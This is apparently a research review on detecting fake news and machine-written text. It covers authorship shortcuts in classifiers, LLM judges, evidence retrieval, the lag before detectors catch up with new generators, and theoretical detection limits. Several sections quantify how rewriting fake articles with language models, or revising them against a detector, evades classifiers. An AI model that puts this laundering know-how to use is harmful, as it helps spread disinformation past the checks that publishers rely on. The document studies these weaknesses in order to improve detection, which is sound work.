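The researchers then had ChatGPT reword true articles. The large RoBERTa had recognised 81% of the true articles written by people, but it recognised only 24% of the reworded ones and labelled the rest false. The rewording had changed little of the substance, and an automatic measure put the similarity in meaning at 0.95 out of 1. Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs from each collection and found the new versions about as readable and believable as the originals.

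The error comes from the training data, in which every ChatGPT article was false. A rule that labeled all machine-written text false and everything else true would have caught half of the false training articles without mislabeling any true ones. Authorship detectors learn shortcuts such as paragraph counts in the same way.

Su and colleagues looked for this shortcut in countable features such as pronouns, quotation marks and word length. ChatGPT's fakes differed from true human articles more than human-written fakes did. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on all the features, then again without those that set ChatGPT's fakes apart from human ones. The second version caught 87% of ChatGPT's fakes instead of 96%, and 54% of human-written fakes instead of 47%. It also recognised fewer true human articles, 72% instead of 77%, so the discarded features had carried some useful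 information.

To fix this, they added true articles reworded by ChatGPT to the training data, so that machine style no longer implied falsehood. The large RoBERTa then recognised 91% of the reworded true articles, up from 24%, and caught 84% of human-written fakes, up from 78%. All ten classifiers improved greatly on the reworded articles. But the before-and-after comparison covers only those two kinds of article, not true articles written by people, which still make up most of the news.

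### Changing the training mix

The missing figure appears in the follow-up study that separated authorship from truth. Su and colleagues varied the training mix across three imagined stages of the news supply. People wrote all true news in the past, people and models each write half of it in the present, and models write it all in a possible future. Within each stage, they varied the share of fake training articles that came from ChatGPT, from none to all. The table gives the percentage of GossipCop++ test articles that the large RoBERTa judged correctly.

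| Who wrote the true training articles | Training fakes by ChatGPT | True, by people | True, reworded by ChatGPT | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| People | A third | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| People | All | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Half and half | None | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| Half and half | Half | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
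| Half and half | All | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| ChatGPT | None | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT | A third | 18.1 | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| ChatGPT | All | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

A classifier learns to use authorship as a sign of whether an article is true when one kind of author appears under only one label in its training data. When ChatGPT wrote half of the true training articles and none of the fake ones, the classifier learned to treat machine text as true, and it caught 20% of ChatGPT's fakes but 80% of those written by people. When ChatGPT wrote all the true articles and people wrote all the fakes, the classifier did little more than detect authorship and caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes.

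Replacing a third of those human-written fakes with ChatGPT's raised that 4% to 98%. But the same classifier then recognised only 18% of the true articles written by people, which makes the gain less impressive. It may not have learned much about truth in machine text either. ChatGPT's fakes were shorter and more uniform in length than its rewordings of real articles, so the classifier could have told them apart by length, a result of how the researchers had made them.

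The remedy made the classifier worse at recognising true articles written by people. When trained on half human-written and half machine-generated articles under both labels, it did well on ChatGPT's articles, true or false, but recognised only 67% of true articles by people. When trained on the same fakes but only human-written true articles, it recognised 81%.

Su and colleagues advise training only on human-written articles, true and false, when nobody knows how much of the news is generated. In such training data everything comes from people, so authorship can't serve as a clue. The resulting classifier, in the top row, has no very weak column. That matters because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

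accuracy = Σ (share of each kind of article in the news × accuracy on that kind)

Whatever the shares of the four kinds of article, a classifier's overall accuracy must lie between the lowest and highest figures in its row. That range is 78% to 85% for the classifier trained on people's articles and 67% to 99% for the one trained on an even mix of all four kinds. If 85% of a news stream were true and written by people, 8% true and reworded, 5% false and written by people, and 2% false and generated, the classifier trained on people's articles would be right 83% of the time and the one trained on the mix 70%. If the shares were instead 10%, 70%, 5% and 15%, the classifier trained on the mix would do better, at 86% against 81%. A publisher rarely knows these shares, and they keep changing.

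The advice applies only to familiar subjects. RoBERTa trained on human-written celebrity news recognised 31% of the true human-written articles in PolitiFact++, which covers politics. For unfamiliar subjects, Su and colleagues recommend adding some machine-written text to the training data, because accuracy then falls less between one collection and the other. Part of the reason it falls less is that it starts lower. The classifier trained on an even mix recognised only 22% of the same true articles, but it did better on human-written fakes and on both true and fake machine-written articles. It caught all of ChatGPT's political fakes, compared with 78% for the classifier trained only on human-written news.

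Even the classifier in the best row would be hard to use in a newsroom. If 100 of 10,000 human-written articles were false, it would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 1,610 true ones, so more than 95% of its flags would be mistakes.

### Laundered fakes

In those experiments, ChatGPT wrote the fakes from a headline and a description. In laundering, a model rewrites a complete fake article that a person wrote, changing the style but keeping the false claim. Both Su studies found generated fake news easier to detect than human-written fake news, but according to *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), several studies have found it considerably harder, especially when a model rewrites it to sound more credible.

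Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 classifiers on two collections of short texts reworded by a GPT model, a Llama model and Pegasus, an older paraphrasing program. On 10,554 items about COVID-19, all 17 classifiers did best on the original human text. Rewording by GPT lowered their F1 by 0.01 to 0.05, and rewording by Pegasus lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07. A BERT classifier, for instance, fell from 0.93 to 0.92 on GPT's versions and to 0.88 on Pegasus's.

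These losses are small, and the largest may not be due to style. Pegasus preserved the meaning of the originals much less well than the other two models, so some of its versions may no longer have made the same claim. The other collection contains short statements by politicians, each given one of six grades of truthfulness. Results there were inconsistent, and the classifiers mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.26 even on the original text, which is too close to guessing to show how laundering affects them.

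Das and Dodge suggest that rewording misleads the classifiers by changing a text's sentiment. In one of their examples, Llama reworded a gloomy false COVID-19 item to be mildly positive, and BERT then classified it as true. But GPT's rewordings substantially changed the sentiment of only about 7% of the COVID-19 items. Sentiment may explain individual errors, and the researchers call for a fuller study.

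A later experiment on whole articles separated changes of style from changes of content. Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite 1,000 fake articles once. Three language models then judged whether each rewrite still made the original false claim. The test used only the 906 articles for which all three rewrites were judged to keep the claim, along with 906 true articles written by people. The four classifiers were trained only on human-written articles. Two were simple programs that weigh the words and word pairs in a text, and two were large encoders. The table gives their F1 on the fake class.

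| Classifier | Original fakes | Rewritten by GPT-4o | By Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Word weights, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

The true articles were the same in every column, so the drop in F1 comes entirely from missed fakes. DeBERTa's F1 of 0.738 means that it caught about 59% of the fakes after one model rewrote them once, down from at least 97% before.

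Gemini was the worst model for two of the four classifiers, and for logistic regression it was worse than GPT-4o by only 0.001, so the table doesn't fully support Mehdiyev's conclusion that each classifier has a different worst model. Testing on a single model's rewrites can still mislead, since DeBERTa lost 0.09 on GPT-4o's and 0.25 on Claude's. RoBERTa-large lost about half as much as DeBERTa despite having more weights by the paper's own count, which counts against Mehdiyev's argument that bigger classifiers are more fragile.

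The near-perfect scores on the original fakes may not show that the classifiers can judge truth. The collection dates from 2016 and 2017. Its true articles are mainstream American political reporting, and its fakes come from hyperpartisan sites that wrote in an emotional style. A classifier could reach 0.98 by learning each group of publishers' writing style. All three models shortened the fakes' sentences by roughly 30% and halved the rate of exclamation marks, which removed much of the difference in style.

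This probably explains why laundered fakes were harder to catch here, while ChatGPT's fakes were easier in the Su studies. Even when Su and colleagues trained classifiers only on human-written gossip, ChatGPT's fakes were not consistently harder to catch, and the large RoBERTa caught more of them than of the human-written fakes. The classifiers' verdicts followed the style of the articles in both cases. ChatGPT's sample article about a celebrity couple's panic room opens with "In a shocking move", so it kept the tone of the gossip it came from. Claude and the others moved political fakes towards the sober tone that the classifiers associated with true news.

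Writing style can help identify the kind of publisher without showing whether an article is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stylistic features distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. The paper argues that style is a plausible but not yet sufficient explanation for why real entertainment news gets labeled fake, so some errors on GossipCop++ may come from its subject matter.

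### General-purpose models as judges

A general-purpose model not trained on labelled fakes cannot have learned the shortcut from them, but it can still judge by tone. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether articles from three collections were real or fake. They then asked about versions of the articles with the same facts but a tone that suggested the opposite verdict.

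Averaged over four sets of restyled articles, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its former level. Llama 3 classified 87% of the original articles in the LUN collection correctly, but only 37% of those in the worst restyled set, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the original LUN articles, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of less than two percentage points. On the restyled versions, all three models stayed about 95% confident while being wrong at least half the time. A newsroom that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human editor would therefore miss most of these errors.

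Singh and colleagues traced nearly all of the damage to sensational and emotional rewrites, while neutral ones left the models' confidence about as reliable as before. GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. The researchers also did not check whether the same rewrites would hurt the models on an unrelated task, such as naming an article's topic, so the drop could partly reflect text that was unfamiliar to the models in general. The three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger ones may be less affected.

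GPT-4o, a bigger model, also did not reliably catch generated fakes that people had worked on. In a spring 2024 competition at Penn State, described in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 110 students and staff used language models to help create 252 fake stories. Another 84 people each judged 18 stories, nine fake and nine real, without using the internet. GPT-4o judged the same stories.

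People and GPT-4o each recognised about 60% of the fakes. GPT-4o was about 68% better than people at recognising the real stories, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its training on recent online news. If so, it partly remembered those stories, and its advantage would shrink on events after its training ended. With only 35 real stories, a few familiar ones could also make a large difference. People knew they were looking for fakes and tended to call real stories false. GPT-4o had particular trouble with fakes about local matters, which it had probably read little about.

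### Checking claims against evidence

A classifier that judges from the text alone can't check claims about events that its training data doesn't cover. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) asked GPT-4o to judge, without search, 3,212 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined between 2016 and 2024. It was almost perfect on old claims, probably because its training data covered them, but did worse on claims from around and after the end of that data in late 2023. Adding Google search results largely restored its performance.

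When a model searches for a well-known claim, the results may include a fact-checker's verdict that it only has to copy. Models can also score higher because the claims themselves get easier. On 9,244 claims from PolitiFact, models without search were more accurate on more recent claims, even those newer than their training data. A small RoBERTa classifier showed the same trend. Chen and colleagues found that recent false political claims were more sensational and took less knowledge to reject, which made the test easier for the same models.

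To avoid both problems, they built a new test from 402 NBC News items published in March 2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model made a false version of each item and revised it repeatedly after feedback from a detector. The researchers scored several models on the first and last versions. The models were given either no evidence, an archive of 811,000 news articles from that month, or Google results, with all NBC pages removed from the evidence. The table gives AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random true item as more plausible than a random false one.

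| Evidence | GPT-4o, first version | GPT-4o, last version | Llama 3.1, first version | Llama 3.1, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.488 | 0.605 | 0.540 |
| News archive | 0.824 | 0.649 | 0.813 | 0.674 |
| Google results | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.933 | 0.866 |

Without evidence, both models did little better than guessing, even before any revision. They also doubted some true stories only because the stories were new to them. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of some real NBC items at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. With the archive, its average score for true items rose from 7.8 to 9.3.

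The revisions hurt most when the models used the archive, as expected, since the feedback had come from GPT-4o with that same archive. With Google results, each model's score fell by only 0.07. People with access to Google judged 99 of 100 final-version items correctly, so enough information to find the errors was still available. The models had trouble using what they found, especially when the retrieved reports did not plainly contradict the false detail. The items averaged only about 41 words before they were falsified, so these results may not carry over to full-length articles that mix many true and false claims.

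Retrieved evidence helps only if it is about the same story as the article. *RADAR* (2026), a fake-news detector unrelated to the authorship detector of that name, sorts articles by how much their wording overlaps with the closest passage it retrieved. The table shows its AUROC with and without retrieval.

| Overlap with the closest passage | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
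| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| 0.75 and above | 0.546 | 0.654 |

Retrieval helped only when the evidence was at least loosely related, and then it added about 0.1. Near-copies of an article were no more useful than moderately similar reports, so the system did more than look up the same text. Even with good evidence, the system never scored above 0.7, which is far from reliable.

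Other evidence-based systems score much higher on older claims. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that uses GPT-4 and searches repeatedly, refining its query each time. The extension reached F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.87 on PolitiFact and on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements, ahead of eleven other methods. Fact-checkers had already ruled on the claims in both collections, so some of that performance may come from retrieving or memorizing the verdicts, the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified.

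### Which approach ages more slowly?

Classifiers that check claims against evidence hold up better against new generators than those that judge style. A false claim remains false after a new model rewrites it, so reports that contradict it still apply. A classifier that relies on style can lose much of its accuracy when a model changes the prose, as DeBERTa did on Claude's rewrites. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two approaches were not tested on the same articles. If anything, the comparison favours the style-based classifiers, because Mehdiyev's fakes were rewritten once, while those of Chen and colleagues were revised several times.

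The two kinds of system also need different upkeep. As generators change, a style-based classifier needs newly labelled articles, including true generated ones, or it will go back to treating generated text as fake. Such collections are slow to appear. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) still tests its method on GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, whose generated articles come from GPT-3.5. An evidence checker mainly needs a current archive or a working search engine, and it needs no new labels when a new generator appears.

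Checking a story against retrieved reports remains weakest on breaking and local news, where there may be no other report to retrieve. The model then has to judge by how plausible the story sounds. GPT-4o scored 0.585 when judging this way, on fakes that had not yet been revised to fool it.

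## How do detectors catch up with a new generator?

Developers usually teach an authorship detector a new generator's style by retraining it on samples of that generator's writing. Pangram's users waited about ten weeks for such an update for GPT-5.4. Researchers have proposed faster methods that learn from unlabelled texts, reduce the work of each update, or try to recognise new models without having seen their writing.

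### Retraining step by step

A detector's developer first collects text from the new model. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* describes a pipeline that did this for 21 generators. It turned texts from ten human collections, including *New York Times* articles and the BBC articles in XSum, into prompts to rewrite the text or write a new one from its details. For each batch, the pipeline randomly chose one of four sampling settings, which ranged from always picking the most likely next word to allowing much more variation. It also supplied the first words of each reply, which made it easy to separate the article from any surrounding remarks that a detector could otherwise learn to recognise instead of the prose.

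Each prompt comes from one human text, which gives a trained detector the matched pairs it needs. The pipeline then balanced the training set by token count, between human and machine text and among the generators. Huang and colleagues, who worked with scientific papers, never used passages from one paper for both training and testing. They also discarded the 0.3% of generated passages that shared more than a tenth of their eight-word sequences with the original. A model can reproduce parts of a scientific paper or news article that was in its own training data.

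Samples of a model's text are cheap to collect. Huang and colleagues paid about $390 for some 12,500 passages from five proprietary models, even though every request included the full source of a paper.

Next, the developer trains the detector on old and new examples together. Training on the new ones alone risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a program loses what it learned earlier as its weights adjust to new material. But *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some developers can't keep every old text for retraining, because of licences or cost.

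Retraining changes the scores that a detector gives to human texts, so the developer also has to reset the threshold. Huang and colleagues scored about 350,000 human passages with each of their detectors and set the threshold so that only the permitted share scored above it. At a false-positive rate of 0.005%, that share is about 18 passages.

Finally, the developer checks that the new version still catches old generators and doesn't flag more human writing than before. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for Pangram's May 2026 update, gives a false-positive rate of 0.03% on 100,199 news articles in several languages, or about 30 articles. It gives miss rates for academic writing, creative writing and a sample of chatbot answers, but none for generated news. The update also did slightly worse on one kind of human writing, text put through Google Translate.

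### Ten weeks for GPT-5.4

The detection lag is the time between a generator's release and a detector's return to its former detection rate. Estimating it for Pangram requires the dates of its updates. The table draws on the company's announcements, including *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026). The date for version 4 comes from *Pangram 4 review*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI.

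| Version | Release in 2026 | Improvement that the company claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 16 January | Better on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 3.2 | 27 February | Better on Claude 4.6 |
| 3.3 | 13 May | Better on Claude 4.7 and on GPT-5.4 and later |
| 4 | 29 July | One sixth as many missed texts overall |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, six days after version 3.2 of the detector came out. When Ren and colleagues tested version 3.2 that month, it caught 34 of 100 abstracts written by GPT-5.4. Version 3.3 came out 69 days after GPT-5.4, and a corrected version, 3.3.2, followed five days later. Ren and colleagues found much better detection after that correction, which puts the lag on their scientific abstracts at about ten weeks. Nobody published a series of tests between March and May, and nobody has measured the lag on news.

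Collecting texts from a new generator cannot account for most of that time. Masrour had over a thousand texts by GPT-5.4 within a day of its release. But Pangram flagged nearly all of them, so the company's own test gave it no reason to hurry. In May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in "the last few weeks". A developer that tests a detector only on texts from its own pipeline may start retraining late because it doesn't know the detector is failing on other texts.

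Pangram also reported a threefold improvement over version 3.2 on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold one on Claude Opus 4.7, but it did not publish the underlying rates. If these figures refer to detection rates, version 3.2 caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro's texts and less than a quarter of Claude's, since no rate can exceed 100%. That would fit the 34% that Ren and colleagues measured on GPT-5.4. The figures could instead describe a drop in missed texts.

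Some new models cause no lag. Pangram's *Can AI Detectors Catch GPT-4.5?* reports that the company's detector remained highly effective on that model without retraining. When a detector does need an update, the lag depends partly on its release schedule. Pangram released updates 6 to 11 weeks apart in the first seven months of 2026, so a model that appeared just before one update might not be covered until the next.

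Version 4 of Pangram's detector is six times larger than its predecessor. Pangram says it catches 99.66% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The detector's model card, reproduced by eesel AI, lists miss rates for 26 generators, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.61% for Grok 4.3. Version 4 missed 0.5% of text from the Gemini family, compared with 5.1% for the previous version.

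Pangram also found no meaningful relation between a generator's release date and how easy it was to detect. That result covers generators available when the company built and tested the detector, so it doesn't show how well the detector will work on models released afterwards. By late 2026 the company had moved on to version 4.1, which caught 97% of fully generated texts in the test by Desai and colleagues.

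### What a few hundred new samples can do

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out while Huang and colleagues were preparing their October 2026 paper, so they could test their detectors on models the detectors had not been trained on. They had each model write 100 proofs and 100 paragraphs of ordinary prose to fill gaps in mathematical and scientific papers from 2021. They then ran Pangram 4 and three detectors of their own, all built on the open model Qwen3.5. One took as input a paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it. Another used text extracted from the PDF, and the third, SnapJudge, used an image of the page.

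The researchers then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data, about 1.5% of the total, and retrained their detectors. The table gives the percentage of generated passages that each detector caught. Pangram used its built-in threshold, which the company says wrongly flags 0.004% of human texts, and the other detectors used thresholds set to wrongly flag 0.005%. The rows for older models show averages across five proprietary models whose text was in the original training data, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

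| Generator | Pangram 4 on extracted text | Text detector, before | Text detector, after | SnapJudge, before | SnapJudge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, older models | 32 | 75 | n/a | 78 | n/a |
| Proofs, GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 27 | 65 | 20 | 75 |
| Proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 39 | 62 | 43 | 59 |
| Prose, older models | 69 | 86 | n/a | 86 | n/a |
| Prose, GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 41 | 55 | 22 | 64 |
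| Prose, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 42 | 47 | 27 | 60 |

Pangram 4 detected at most 25% of the passages from either new model, even when it was given the LaTeX source. That figure includes passages it labelled as only partly machine-written. Its makers did not test it on mathematical text, which helps to explain its poor result on older proofs. That does not explain why detection of prose fell from 69% to about 22%, because the researchers obtained the old and new passages in the same way. News articles contain no formulas and are usually longer than these passages, so Pangram would probably do better on news by the same models.

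A small amount of new data helped a lot but did not end the lag. SnapJudge came close to its former rate only on GPT-6 Astra's proofs. On prose, it stayed more than 20 points below its rate for older models. The text detector, which is the most similar to a newsroom's tool, still missed about half of the new models' prose.

More samples did not reliably bring larger gains. The researchers added over three times as many passages by Claude Opus 5.5 as by GPT-6 Astra, yet every detector improved more on GPT-6 Astra. The LaTeX detector's rate on Claude's prose rose only from 41.5% to 42.0%. With only 100 test passages per cell, differences of a few points could be chance, and the figures after retraining come from a single training run. The retraining test covers only the two new models, so it does not show whether the detectors still caught text from older models as well as before.

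The loss was much smaller in an earlier experiment in the same paper. Huang and colleagues left each of four proprietary models out of training in turn and tested the detector on the missing one. SnapJudge lost about 7 points on proofs and 4 on prose. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, since the earlier experiment allowed 0.1% false positives, twenty times as many as the later one. But the models left out were also from the same generation as those that remained, and leaving out such a model is a poor test of how a detector will handle the next generation.

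### Learning from unlabelled texts

Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, in which a detector learns from the unlabelled texts that customers submit. The method relies on one model's outputs resembling each other. A single article by a new model may pass for human, but many such articles in a batch will differ from known human writing in the same way and so form a cluster.

In its simplest form, the method needs a set of verified human texts and a batch of incoming ones. It looks for a detector that does two things:

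- labels every verified human text as human
- labels as few of the incoming texts as possible as human

The first condition protects human authors whose incoming texts resemble the verified ones. The second pushes everything else into the machine class, including text by a model nobody has sampled. Ren and colleagues prove that the best solution separates human text from both old and new machine text, provided some rule can separate them and incoming human texts come from the same distribution as verified ones.

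In practice, the share of incoming texts written by people is unknown. The researchers used an existing algorithm, (TED)ⁿ, that alternates between estimating this share and training the detector. Suppose 20% of the verified human texts and 12% of the incoming texts score above some very human-looking level. If no machine text scores that high, people wrote 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, of the incoming texts. Out of 1,000 incoming texts, the algorithm sets aside the 600 that look most human, treats the other 400 as machine text, and trains the detector to tell them apart from the verified human texts. The improved detector gives a better estimate of the share, and the cycle repeats. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

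Ren and colleagues tested this on single sentences from scientific abstracts, using the same encoder as their ordinary detectors. Those detectors' detection rate had fallen to 55% on one unseen generator. After adaptation, detection rates came close to those of a detector trained on labelled text from the generator being tested, and sometimes exceeded them. A variant that also kept labelled text from older generators did about as well. The researchers expect this variant to work best in practice because it keeps what a commercial detector has already learned.

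Detectors can also adapt to changes in human writing by starting from known machine text and learning how people now write from the incoming batch. A detector trained this way wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences from both 2010 and 2020, while the ordinary detector's false-positive rate rose from 14% to 27%. But it was worse at catching machine text, and a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for accusing anyone.

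The method needs a batch of texts, so it can't handle the most common request, a verdict on one article. A social media platform or a detection company could collect enough texts, but an editor with a single freelance submission could not. The researchers also set every threshold at 0.5 and did not report how many new-model texts the method catches when it may wrongly flag only one human text in 1,000. The method also relies on verified human text, which is a problem for news. If a war or an election fills the batch with subjects and phrases that the verified articles lack, the method could mistake the new subject for a new generator and label human reporting as machine-generated.

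### Adding a generator without retraining everything

Sun and colleagues' method, RidgeFT, is meant to make the update itself less work. It identifies which generator wrote a text, with "human" as one of the possible answers. They fine-tune an encoder once, on the first set of generators, and then freeze it. The frozen encoder always converts a given text into the same numbers, so training on a new generator cannot alter what the system has learned about the old ones.

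The system adjusts these numbers to reduce the influence of topic and length, then expands them into a list of 4,096 values, *z*, through a fixed random transformation. For each class it stores three totals: the number of texts, the sum of their lists, and the sum of the products of every pair of values within a list. The final classifier, *W*, follows directly from these totals:

*W* = (*A* + *λI*)⁻¹ *B*

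*A* combines the sums of products for all classes, and *B* holds the sums of the lists, one column per class. *I* is the identity matrix, and the small constant *λ* keeps the solution stable. Both *A* and *B* give more weight to classes with few texts, so that larger classes do not outweigh a generator with a small sample. When a new generator appears, the developer computes its totals, adds them to the table and solves the equation again. The developer can delete the old texts, because solving the equation requires only the totals. For six classes, the stored data take up 782 megabytes, or 46 after compression.

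The main test started with five classes and added a sixth, using academic and social media texts by people and by models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. After the update, RidgeFT's F1 averaged 0.886 over all classes, against 0.849 for the best competing method. Its F1 was 0.902 on the old classes and 0.804 on the new one, where it beat its nearest rival by 0.107. In one setting, cutting the new generator's training texts to 5% of the full set left the overall F1 between 0.908 and 0.919, so a developer who could get only a small sample would lose little performance.

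These scores would be higher if the detector only had to tell human from machine text, because here attributing a GPT-4o mini text to Llama counts as an error. RidgeFT still needs labelled samples of each new generator, so it shortens training but not the time it takes to notice a problem and collect text. In a social media test that began with three classes, F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.868 to 0.855 as three more were added one at a time. Sun and colleagues expect the frozen encoder to fail eventually as new models diverge from those it was trained on, and they suggest refreshing it periodically. The main tests covered only academic and social media text, though RidgeFT also kept its lead over the competing methods on the RAID benchmark, which includes news.

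### Looking for traits that all generators share

A detector that recognised machine writing in general would not lag behind new generators. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to approach this by separating the traits of particular generators from those that generators share. Their detector passes each text through the encoder BERT and then through two branches. One branch learns to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and the other learns to identify which generator wrote it.

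Training separates the two branches' features in three ways. It penalises each branch for keeping more information about the text than its task requires. It also mixes features from each branch into the other, so that each must do its task despite the interference. The final stage freezes the classifiers at the end of the two branches, then adjusts each branch so that its own classifier succeeds on its features and the other classifier fails on them. If the generator classifier can no longer tell Llama from GPT using features from the human-or-machine branch, that branch has presumably stopped relying on traits peculiar to either model.

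Pu and colleagues tested the detector on 20 models in seven families from the MAGE benchmark. They trained it on six families and tested it on the seventh. The table compares its accuracy with that of plain BERT trained on the same texts. Humans wrote half of the texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Family left out of training | Plain BERT | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% |
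| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The method helped most on the families that plain BERT detected poorly, though FLAN-T5 was still not easy to detect. Training on more families also helped. With the number of training texts fixed at 12,000, accuracy on the unseen OPT family rose from 73.1% with two training families to 83.2% with five, while plain BERT rose from 72.8% to 78.1%. David's comparison of detectors trained on one company's models or two had pointed the other way, but it used only three training runs and a much stricter threshold. Pu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which do not show whether the gain from variety would hold if false positives were limited to 1% or 0.1%.

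All 20 generators date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers say the method may need careful tuning in each new setting. It scored 82.7% on the unseen GPT family, misjudging about one text in six. A detector trained on the output of models in that family, such as GPT-3.5, catches their texts almost every time.

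## Are newer models becoming undetectable?

Retraining can restore a detector's accuracy only while generated text still differs from human text. If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could beat guessing, however many samples it was trained on. Generators have become somewhat harder to detect since 2023, but the best detectors have improved faster, and in late 2026 the strongest still identified about 97% of fully generated texts.

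### The limit on any detector

Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a person writes a particular text *x*, and *M*(*x*) the probability that a given model writes it. The total variation distance between the two, or TV, is

TV = ½ × Σ |*H*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 when people and the model write identically and 1 when no text could come from both. TV is also the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set of texts can show. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on generated texts and the accuracy on human ones, therefore has a ceiling, which Ren and colleagues state for any yes-or-no classifier:

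balanced accuracy = (1 + detection rate − false-positive rate) ÷ 2 ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

In the earlier one-marker example, the bell curves for human articles (average 2) and the new model's articles (average 4) cross at 3. A detector that flags articles above 3 catches 84% of the new model's articles and wrongly flags 16% of the human ones. The difference, 0.68, is the total variation distance (TV). If the two kinds of article differed only in this marker, no detector could exceed 84% balanced accuracy on a single article.

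A similar limit applies to AUROC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

The right-hand side is the area under the highest possible curve, where the detection rate always equals the false-positive rate plus TV, up to 100%. The table gives the ceilings for several values of TV.

| TV | Balanced accuracy, at most | AUROC, at most | Detection rate at 1% false positives, at most |
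|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.68 | 84% | 0.95 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

Even the best possible detector may not reach some of these ceilings. In the one-marker example, it has an AUROC of 0.92 and catches only 37% of the new model's articles at a 1% false positive rate.

The last column matters most to anyone who accuses a writer because a detector flagged their text. Catching 90% of generated texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. If models' output became more like human writing, detectors would become useless for accusations long before they did no better than chance.

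### Several articles from one source

A month after Sadasivan and colleagues posted their paper, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that several texts from the same source can reveal whether a machine wrote them, even when one text is not enough. Investigators often have more than one article from the same source.

Averaging the marker over batches of nine articles shows why. The mean is still 2 for people and 4 for the model, but the standard deviation of the averages falls from 1 to ⅓. A threshold of 3 is then three standard deviations from either mean, so it classifies 99.9% of batches correctly. Even a threshold strict enough to flag only one human batch in 1,000 catches 99.8% of the model's batches.

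Chakraborty and colleagues put this in general form. For *n* independent texts, the distance between the two kinds of batch is

TV for *n* texts = 1 − exp(−*nC* + smaller terms)

Here *C* is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. It is above zero unless their writing is statistically identical. In the one-marker example *C* is 0.5, so each extra article removes roughly 40% of the remaining overlap. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1 ÷ TV², so halving TV, the distance between human and machine writing, requires about four times as many articles.

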